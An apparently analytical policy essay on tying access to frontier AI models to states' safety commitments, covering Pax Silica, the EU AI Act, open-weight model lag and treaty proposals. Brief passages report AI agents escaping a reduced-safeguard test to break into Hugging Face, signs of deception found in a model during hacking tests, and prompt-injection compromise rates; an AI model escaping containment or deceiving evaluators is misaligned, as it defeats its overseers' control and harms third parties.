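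At the same time, France and others were trying to regain access. Governments could reasonably do this while pursuing domestic models, because those would take years and the banks needed protection immediately. This is awkward for a supplier hoping to use access as leverage, because the states that want a model most urgently are also learning not to depend on it.

The United Arab Emirates moved closer to the United States. It allowed G42 to accept the 2024 assurances, had joined the main American initiative on AI supply chains by June 2026, and signed a further declaration in November. The country has its own Falcon family of models, but its commitments to Washington mostly concern where technology comes from and who may obtain it. These commitments are evidence that access to American computing power can influence a wealthy recipient's choice of partners, but only weak evidence about whether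 it would accept limits on what it trains.

### Britain's access for safety testing

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, some of them before release. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release, and had then reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' summary, notes that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment. The evidence for both the request and the reversal comes from the Telegraph's report.

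At the time, the administration had not published its framework for releasing new models. Two days after the report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear, among other things, whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

Whatever conditions a supplier attaches to ordinary use, withholding a model from the institute would remove a safety measure immediately, in exchange for a commitment that might never come. Britain was asking for early access so that it could look for dangers, and its findings could help American developers and users too. The institute was a competent tester, and in July it and its American counterpart had jointly assessed the hacking abilities of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

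### What the EU and Singapore signed

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. It began in December 2025 with the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration*, which mentions that trustworthy systems are essential to security and prosperity but focuses on reliable supplies and economic partnership.

The EU joined Pax Silica around the second summit, on 25 June 2026. Member counts differ. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21, including the EU and the United States. The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* adds Chile, El Salvador and Panama, for a total of 24. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Some reports give a larger number because another 2026 document, on AI opportunity, had 35 signatories.

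The EU therefore joined while the order on Fable 5 was still in force. It had probably decided to join before the order was issued, because two weeks is very little time for the EU to agree on anything. The timing is therefore weak evidence that European governments joined to reassure Washington and regain access. The EU reportedly insisted that its own legislation was not negotiable. Joining did not require it to repeal the AI Act, whose powers over general-purpose models were due to become enforceable in August.

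The argument for conditional access assumes that the supplier wants more safety regulation than the recipient does. In this case, however, Europe had the stricter law, and the United States had publicly opposed global AI rules. If the United States had made access to the best models conditional on friendlier regulation, Europe could have gained access by weakening its safety rules. Such a deal would face large political obstacles, but a supplier with real leverage could use it to weaken safety rules as well as to strengthen them.

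Singapore provides a second test. It signed the original Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. It also signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists it among ten signatories, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten, though some reports leave Singapore out. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, which may explain why some counts are higher.

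The signatories agreed that theft or illicit transfer of sensitive technology threatens their security, and that they share the task of protecting that technology. They proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The declaration mentions the misuse of technology but does not require signatories to test models, report incidents or limit training.

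The new American chip rule came out the next day, and Singapore was reportedly among the five countries it brought under licensing. If so, twice endorsing the protection of sensitive technology did not exempt Singapore from new restrictions. The United States may have had good reasons, since signing a declaration does not stop a local reseller from diverting chips, and a licence requirement lets officials check each sale.

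Singapore signed the declaration before the licensing rule, so the rule itself cannot have prompted it to sign. It might have known that the rule was coming and hoped for better treatment, or it might have signed because it already belonged to Pax Silica. Either way, other governments could conclude that signing brings little benefit. If licences go to signatories and non-signatories on the same terms, selectivity is zero and licensing gives governments no extra reason to sign. If signatories later get licences faster, some of that incentive would return.

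### Rules that states adopted anyway

For nearly all of this period, businesses in most countries could buy ordinary access to frontier models without their governments promising anything in return. Some of those governments regulated AI anyway, so unconditional access did not remove every reason to regulate.

Many jurisdictions without a frontier developer have regulated AI, at least on paper. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined laws, official guidance, strategies and draft laws in 20 such jurisdictions that have influence over AI, including the EU. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, and eleven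 had provisions in all four.

The provisions were much less demanding than these totals suggest:

- Only 22 per cent were in binding law.
- Only five jurisdictions had more than one provision in every area.
- Prohibitions on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system is able to do.
- Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.
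- Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

Some governments pursued more ambitious AI regulation than their wealth or AI industry would suggest. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members. None of the four had been offered a restricted model, so domestic concerns, such as fraud or harm to children, are a more likely explanation.

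The pattern fits the joining decision fairly well. When access is unconditional, states adopt measures that require little of them or mainly protect their own people. But Schwab and colleagues give another reason for the weak rules on developers. These governments have to regulate models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. A country may leave out a binding evaluation duty because it cannot enforce one, and conditional access would not change that. Conditional access would have more effect on duties that recipients can carry out themselves, such as reporting incidents or overseeing data centres.

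Domestic law also differs from an international commitment because a government can repeal its own law without breaking a promise to anyone. The closest international example in the survey is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it without being offered access to models in return. Five were in Latin America, and none were in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. States will evidently discuss AI rules while access is unconditional, but their willingness to negotiate a broad convention does not show that they would accept inspections or limits on training.

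### When the recipient sets the terms

The EU AI Act reverses the usual arrangement by requiring developers that want to sell general-purpose models in Europe to accept the AI Office's demands for documents and evaluations. According to Tech Brew, from August 2026 the EU would be able to demand access to the models with the greatest systemic risk and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million on companies that refused.

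Under the Act, a developer must decide whether to comply or lose the European market. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it earns 10 in Europe and the required paperwork costs 1. It complies, and the model used elsewhere stays the same. Now suppose the law requires changes to the model itself. If a separate European version costs 6 and changing the worldwide model costs 4, the developer changes the model everywhere, and users outside Europe benefit too. If both options cost more than 10, it leaves Europe. The difference between changing documents and changing models is central to a dispute about the Act.

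According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that most AI compliance is divisible. A company can give Europeans detailed risk assessments and other customers much less, because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. EU privacy law had more influence abroad because companies had to rebuild systems that they also used elsewhere. Iradukunda argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so following them only in Europe would be too costly. Iradukunda's argument is stronger for training and built-in safeguards, while Christoph's is stronger for reports that a company writes after training.

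Market conditions have one advantage over conditions on access, which is that the duties fall on companies, so the EU does not need to persuade the US government to sign anything. The EU also has a market large enough to bargain with, unlike Kenya or Chile. Smaller states could combine their markets, but they would have to agree on the rules, and each would have to refuse if a company offered it early access for abandoning them.

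Enforcement is harder. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, and the code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's view that repeated delays and political pressure have weakened the AI Act. If Europe carried out its threat to close its market, it would hurt Europeans who use the models.

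The supplier state can also obstruct testing by foreign officials. During the 18 days of the June order, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let European officials test Fable 5. If a similar order coincided with a demand from the EU's AI Office, a company could be penalised by the United States for complying or by the EU for refusing. A lasting arrangement would therefore need some agreement between the United States and the EU, even if the company is the one that must submit to testing.

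### Why the effects are so hard to identify

The period doesn't offer the most useful comparison, which would be between states that had to accept safety commitments to get a model and similar states that got it without them. The June order cut off allies, rivals and Americans on the same day, and it ended before any parliament could have passed a law in response. Even if a government had changed its policy that month, it would be difficult to say why, because the same four weeks included an American executive order on AI, the expansion of Mythos Preview, the G7 summit and a Pax Silica summit.

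Suppliers also choose who gets access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many people depend on, and the United States looked for partners it trusted. Those organisations and states probably differ from the rest in ways that also affect their safety policies, just as countries on a financial blacklist differ from other countries.

Safety policy may sometimes lead to access, rather than result from it. Britain, which had a government institute that could test Mythos competently, received the model before any EU government did. A researcher comparing Britain with the EU could wrongly conclude that access encourages investment in safety, but Britain had made that investment years earlier. Evidence of governments' private reasons is also incomplete. Much of what is known about the G7 talks, ENISA's access and the request about British testing comes from unnamed sources or a single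 newspaper.

A staged release would provide better evidence if the order in which countries received a model were unrelated to their safety policies. A developer short of computing power could draw lots to decide which of several similar countries gets a model first, and ask half of them to set up incident reporting before they receive it. The other half would get the model unconditionally. A year later, researchers could check which governments in each group had a working reporting system.

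## What a state can use instead of restricted models

A state that loses access to a restricted model can download an open-weight model, turn to a rival supplier or build its own model. The better these options are, the less the state will give up to keep its access.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so a four-month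 lag can still mean a sizeable difference in capability.

The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error overlap widely, so the true lag could be much shorter or longer.

The choice of tests matters even more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and hacking. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, but on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it appeared to be only two months behind. A US agency might like to find a large American lead, but CAISI picked its tests in advance and kept some private, so a developer could not easily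 train a model on the questions. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, some of which would require a human with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.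 GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

Later measurements give different figures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, assessed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. The table adds two estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings with dates.

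| Published | Source | Open-weight models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best available | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
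| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | About 3 months |

These figures are all backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. An excluded state needs to know the forward-looking gap, which could be much longer if closed models have just improved sharply. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match them.

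### How Kimi K3 compared

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

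In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded six and seven times.

The agencies called the assessment preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the evaluators gave the models initial access to it. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the evaluators did. The comparison is therefore more relevant to a state that might lose vetted access than to one that uses the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according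 to TechInformed.

Chinese models look closer to the frontier in other comparisons. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that Kimi K3 overturned the belief that they lag six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the hacking results, since a model can be close to the frontier in general and still fail at the hardest exploits.

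The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a brief Russian report, says that DeepSeek scored 73 per cent on two simulated network attacks run by the testing company Vals. Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, scored 81 per cent. If these results hold up, some restricted models have a fairly small advantage even in hacking.

### What a few months are worth

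A ministry that uses AI for office work, such as summarising letters, may lose little by using a model a few months behind the best. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026) covers an analysis in which the research firm RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough to be useful. RedMonk thinks closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open-weight models by April 2026, or July at the latest.

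Some businesses have already switched to Chinese models. These models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. Its customers are probably unusually willing to switch, so this is a poor guide to what governments would do.

In cyber defence, the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before attackers can download something similar. Suppose a hospital network needs three months to fix the holes a new model can find, and an equally good open-weight model appears after six months. With early access, the network finishes three months before the open-weight model arrives. Without it, the network starts on the day attackers get an equally good model and remains exposed for three months. If the lag were only one month, the network would still be exposed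 for two months even with early access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

An excluded state can still benefit from other people's access. If a vetted company repairs a widely used browser, every country gets the update. The state loses most on software that only it uses, such as its tax system. Published repairs can also help attackers find the original flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

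Sometimes a defender is better off with an open-weight model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. According to @IT, it used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead. A state with only public access to closed models could have the same problem in an emergency.

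The lag also affects how much a supplier can ask for. In the earlier joining example, the restricted model was worth 3 more than the substitute, and signing left the state 1.5 worse off before counting access. Suppose these are yearly amounts, denial is certain and the agreement lasts a year. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, the state loses only 1 in access by refusing to sign, so it stays out. It would sign if the lag were longer than six months, or if the supplier also offered each new model, which would maintain the gap all year. Published estimates of the lag fall on both sides of six months.

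### Whether a state can rely on open-weight models

Test scores can overstate what an open-weight model is worth to a government. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and @IT considers it too large to run locally in practice. A state without a suitable data centre would have to rent one, possibly from a company in the same country that denied it access to restricted models.

Open-weight models may also be less secure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the company Gray Swan in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material a model had to read. Within 15 attempts, they compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time. These are the extremes, but a tax office that lets a model read taxpayers' emails should probably worry more about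 this weakness than about a lag of a few months.

States also cannot be sure that developers will keep releasing their best models openly. Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, is closed, Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict later models too, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to withhold weights once the models become dangerous enough (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

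Even if every provider of closed models agreed to refuse access to non-signatories, those states could keep using the weights they had already downloaded. Losing access would hurt them more as closed models improved, but only if developers also stopped publishing better weights. An agreement on access would therefore have to cover open-weight developers, including American ones such as Amazon and Nvidia.

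Some American proposals would increase the supply of open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests protecting AI companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This might win users away from Chinese models, but it would also give states that hadn't signed the safety commitments a better substitute for restricted models. To combine this policy with conditional access, the United States would have to exclude from the published models any capabilities it wanted to bargain with.

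### What China offers

Xi Jinping proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries to give developing nations an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran. Its report mentions no conditions on these proposals or on his July offer to help developing nations strengthen their AI capabilities. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because governments tend to settle such terms in later contracts rather than announce them in summit speeches.

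China would gain more leverage from the cloud platform than from published weights, because it would control access to the models it hosts. But the platform would also be more useful than weights to a country with few computers of its own.

The Manhattan Institute points out that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. These rules can affect a model's answers wherever it runs, but they place no condition on the recipient state, whose government promises nothing. The rules might make the model less attractive, especially for schools or public broadcasting.

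Training and computing power offered with a Chinese model could make it much more valuable to a developing country than expected from its test scores, which would make American terms easier to refuse. The BRICS platform is still a proposal, however. If China eventually asked for diplomatic support or exclusive contracts in return, the country might prefer to accept an American request for incident reporting.

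### What it takes to build one

Building a frontier model means paying again for each new generation. Abecassis and colleagues projected these costs in November 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

By comparison, India gave its national AI programme 10,372 crore rupees in March 2024, about $1.25 billion at the time. That budget must cover computing power, data, start-ups and training for workers, yet it is less than half the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2025.

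Abecassis and colleagues think that no mid-sized economy could keep up alone without spending on a wartime scale. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They propose that mid-sized economies train models together. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so each member would pay less than for a model of its own. The members would also share data and try to attract leading researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, whom a partnership would have to persuade to leave.

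Much of the computing power in the blueprint did not yet exist. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was running with 24,000 AI chips, while five planned European "gigafactories" were each supposed to have more than 100,000 by 2027. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey), written after the summer of 2026, said that Europe still had only about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power and that a substantial gap would probably remain through 2030. New techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, but nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of them at the scale of the largest models.

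A partnership might not need to match American spending. The blueprint cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier with much less money. A model eight months behind would be good enough for most public services. It would be less useful for finding security holes before an adversary does, and a free open-weight model might do that just as well as the partnership's own.

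### Does denial make states build?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make both allies and rivals build alternatives.

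Russia and China would probably have wanted their own satellite navigation systems anyway, since neither could let its armed forces depend on an American one. Galileo is the better comparison because Europe built it despite being allied with the United States. But frontier models fall behind within months, much faster than navigation satellites, which stay useful for years, so European governments would have to keep paying for new models long after the shock of losing access had faded.

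The evidence from AI is still mostly about plans. The British industry group's sovereign model and the multinational partnership are proposals. India's programme and the EU's commitments of over €20 billion for computing infrastructure are better funded, but both came before the June 2026 cut-off and so cannot be responses to it. Mistral was also training models before then. No frontier model is known to have resulted from the cut-off, though six months is very little time to produce one.

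Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models, even though the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The restrictions may have encouraged Beijing to spend more, but China already had a large AI industry and ambitions to lead the field, and its models might have been even better with unrestricted chips. A country without those advantages is more likely to respond to restrictions by downloading a Chinese model than by training its own. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge, along with negotiated guarantees of access and the ability to run models on domestic computers.

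### Why access is not safety

Even a state with dependable access might want to build a model to influence how developers train and test AI. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to frontier models does not make the technology itself less dangerous, and that doing so requires a say in training, oversight and the pace of development. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, which began when OpenAI tested its models with reduced safeguards and failed to contain them. A European government with full access to those models would have had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

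Their argument applies to conditional access too. A recipient state could sign every commitment and receive every model while the supplier's companies kept taking whatever risks they chose. Access for testing is a partial exception, because it lets outsiders look for dangerous behaviour. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey mention that AISI found signs of deception in Mythos 5 during hacking tests. AISI could report this but could not make Anthropic train the model differently.

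Members of a multinational partnership would have that power over their own models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that this would not automatically make the partnership put safety first, and the partnership would have no authority over American or Chinese developers. If it tried to catch up with them, it could add to the competitive pressure in the race models. A recipient state that mainly wants safer American models might get more from asking for a role in testing them, in return for its own commitments, than from helping to pay for another frontier developer.

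## How conditional access schemes are designed

Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to tie AI access to safety commitments. The proposals differ in what members get, what they promise, who checks that they comply and what non-members lose.

### The main proposals

In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed jurisdictional certification, the scheme described earlier in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* compares such an import ban to the practice in aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries without international certification. An import ban mainly threatens countries that sell AI products. Most recipient states buy them, so they would care more about losing supplies.

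The same paper outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. Its main purpose would be to help societies that the market serves badly. More speculatively, the paper suggests offering membership to countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or to limit its military use.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much more far-reaching scheme. One secure international facility would have a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Signatories would ban large training runs everywhere else and share the benefits of the facility's work. They would also deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to this.

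In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a bargain led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments. A poorer member might choose subsidised use of models, computing power reserved for running them, help adapting them to local needs, training or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

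A narrower bargain would involve only the United States and its allies. The allies would get monitored access to frontier models that American companies had not released to the public, and in return they would act at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading.

The strictest scheme is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which it expects would kill everyone. Treaty members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold above which the American rule of January 2025 would have controlled model weights. A new international agency would supervise large groups of AI chips, and non-members would find it very hard to buy chips.

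| Proposal | What members get | What members promise | Who checks | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Trade in AI products with certified states | To meet international standards | An international body | That trade |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Advanced AI, with training and infrastructure | Stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Left open | Access through the Collaborative |
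| MAGIC | Benefits from a single joint developer | No large training runs elsewhere | Members check each other | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Chips for Peace | Model access, computing power, training or cash | Safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation | International experts, other members and powerful members' intelligence services | Frontier chips and software |
| Monitored access for allies | Unreleased frontier models | To stop weaponised AI from spreading | Left open | Those models |
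| Draft superintelligence treaty | AI chips, under supervision | No large training runs or banned research | A new international agency | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

Several of these schemes withhold chips rather than models. Under MIRI's draft, a member would need the owner's consent to use another member's model. Losing chips matters most to states that want to train their own AI, but it also affects those that only want to use it, because open-weight models need hardware to run on. Denying chips can therefore make open-weight models a worse substitute for hosted ones, which widens the access gap for hosted models too. A state could still rent computing power or use a model hosted in China, unless China had joined the scheme.

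Work from 2026 deals more with the terms of access than with new bargains. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after the American order of June 2026, want recipient states to negotiate published criteria for restricting access, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies, and remedies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines how states could relax or leave an agreement.

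### Which access to make conditional

A supplier that made all access conditional would give a state the most to lose, but it would also take everyday tools from people who had no say in their government's decision. Dennis and colleagues point out that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that the world is on course to meet only 17 per cent of the UN's development targets for 2030. If AI can help with farming or medicine, excluding a poor country to secure a commitment such as better incident reporting could do serious harm.

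The supplier could instead keep ordinary access unconditional and attach conditions only to a restricted tier, such as models that find security holes. Suppose this tier has an access gap of 1.5, half the gap in the earlier joining example. The supplier asks for lighter commitments, with a burden of 1.2 instead of 2, and signing still brings a separate benefit of 0.5. The state joins if selectivity is at least (1.2 − 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.47.

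| | All access is conditional | Only the restricted tier is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Access gap | 3 | 1.5 |
| Burden of the commitments | 2 | 1.2 |
| Selectivity needed | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Heaviest burden the state would accept if selectivity were perfect | 3.5 | 2 |

A supplier that offers less access can expect only less burdensome commitments in return. If it offered only the restricted tier in exchange for the original commitments, which have a burden of 2, the state would sign only if the supplier always excluded non-signatories and never cut off a signatory.

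But withholding only the restricted tier also costs the supplier less than withdrawing all access. If the supplier earns 4 a year from the state, and only 0.5 of this comes from the restricted tier, it loses 0.5 rather than 4. The state may therefore find the threat more believable. A selectivity of 0.8 with a gap of 1.5 gives the state as much reason to sign as a selectivity of 0.4 with a gap of 3 (the product is 1.2 in both cases), and a state that refuses keeps its ordinary tools.

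The tier stops working once substitutes are good enough. If the gap falls below 0.7, even perfect selectivity will not get the state to sign. An agreement that named particular models would therefore soon be out of date.

Restricting models that find security holes also weakens the defences of excluded states. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that attackers can use open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts, so a state could lose the best defensive tools while facing attacks made with tools almost as good. Signatories could be harmed too, because criminals who take over a company's network in an excluded state can use its connections to reach customers and suppliers elsewhere.

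One remedy is to guarantee access for some defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest this for cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied states. A supplier could do the same for non-signatories, or give them only the warnings and repairs that the models produce. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares satellite tracking data with other governments, including China, to prevent collisions.

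These exceptions reduce the incentive to sign. If free warnings and repairs were worth 0.5 to a non-signatory, the gap would fall to 1 and the selectivity needed would rise to 0.7. If the supplier instead protected access for the state's defenders, and that access were worth 1, the gap would be 0.5 and the state would not sign. Sharing warnings and repairs while keeping access to the models conditional seems a reasonable compromise.

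Medical discoveries are a poor benefit to withhold from non-members. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their consortium's first products to be scientific advances, which it would distribute among its members. But sharing an advance with one more country costs almost nothing, so members would save almost nothing by keeping a cancer treatment from everyone else, and few governments could defend doing so for long.

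Access may also be worth less to a poor country than its supplier assumes. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the obstacles to benefiting from AI go well beyond access, and include a lack of infrastructure and training. If a government cannot use the restricted model, threatening to withhold it gives the supplier little leverage. The supplier might have more influence if it offered to train the country's engineers.

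### When conditions become coercion

Even a limited scheme allows a powerful state to put pressure on a weaker one. How coercive that pressure is depends partly on what the weaker state already had. A state that refuses the terms for a new model keeps its existing access, while one that loses a service it already had ends up worse off. Fairness is therefore another reason, besides the experimental evidence on rewards, to attach conditions only to new models. Even so, a state that refuses every new model will eventually fall behind its neighbours.

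The conditions a supplier sets also matter. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, many projects that transferred green technology to poorer countries came with restrictive intellectual property clauses. Dennis and colleagues say these clauses made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs. An AI supplier could similarly use a safety agreement to protect its companies from competition.

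An agreement could list the permitted conditions and explain which danger each one reduces. A duty to buy the supplier's cloud services would be hard to justify on those grounds. A supplier might still press for one in private, but the state seeking access could then cite the list in a complaint to other members.

O'Keefe wants the countries likely to receive benefits to lead in deciding which benefits would attract them, and to help shape the whole package from the start. This would probably produce terms that more states would accept, but the bargaining would still be unequal because the supplier would control the models.

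### Whether access or compliance comes first

If access begins when a state signs, the state benefits immediately and its officials can learn to use the models while parliament passes the necessary laws. But the supplier has only the state's promise to comply, and in the tiered example, a state that takes the access and does nothing else saves 0.7 a year until the supplier finds out.

If the state has to comply first, it spends money relying on the supplier's promise. To justify that spending, it would need to believe it had at least a 47 per cent chance of getting access. Governments that saw the United States cut off its allies' access in June 2026 might doubt that. Compliance can also take so long that the model is no longer special by the time the state gets it.

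The two sides could instead move in stages. For example, a state's cybersecurity agency might get the restricted model when the government opened an office for incident reports, and its power companies might get it once the office had handled a test incident correctly. With two equal stages, the state would risk 0.35 instead of 0.7 before its first reward, and the supplier would have less to lose if the state stopped cooperating.

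Staging works badly if one side gets something early that it can keep. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement with computing power or model weights it had already received. Hosted access therefore suits the early stages. If the agreement includes weights at all, they should come late, after the state has built a record of compliance.

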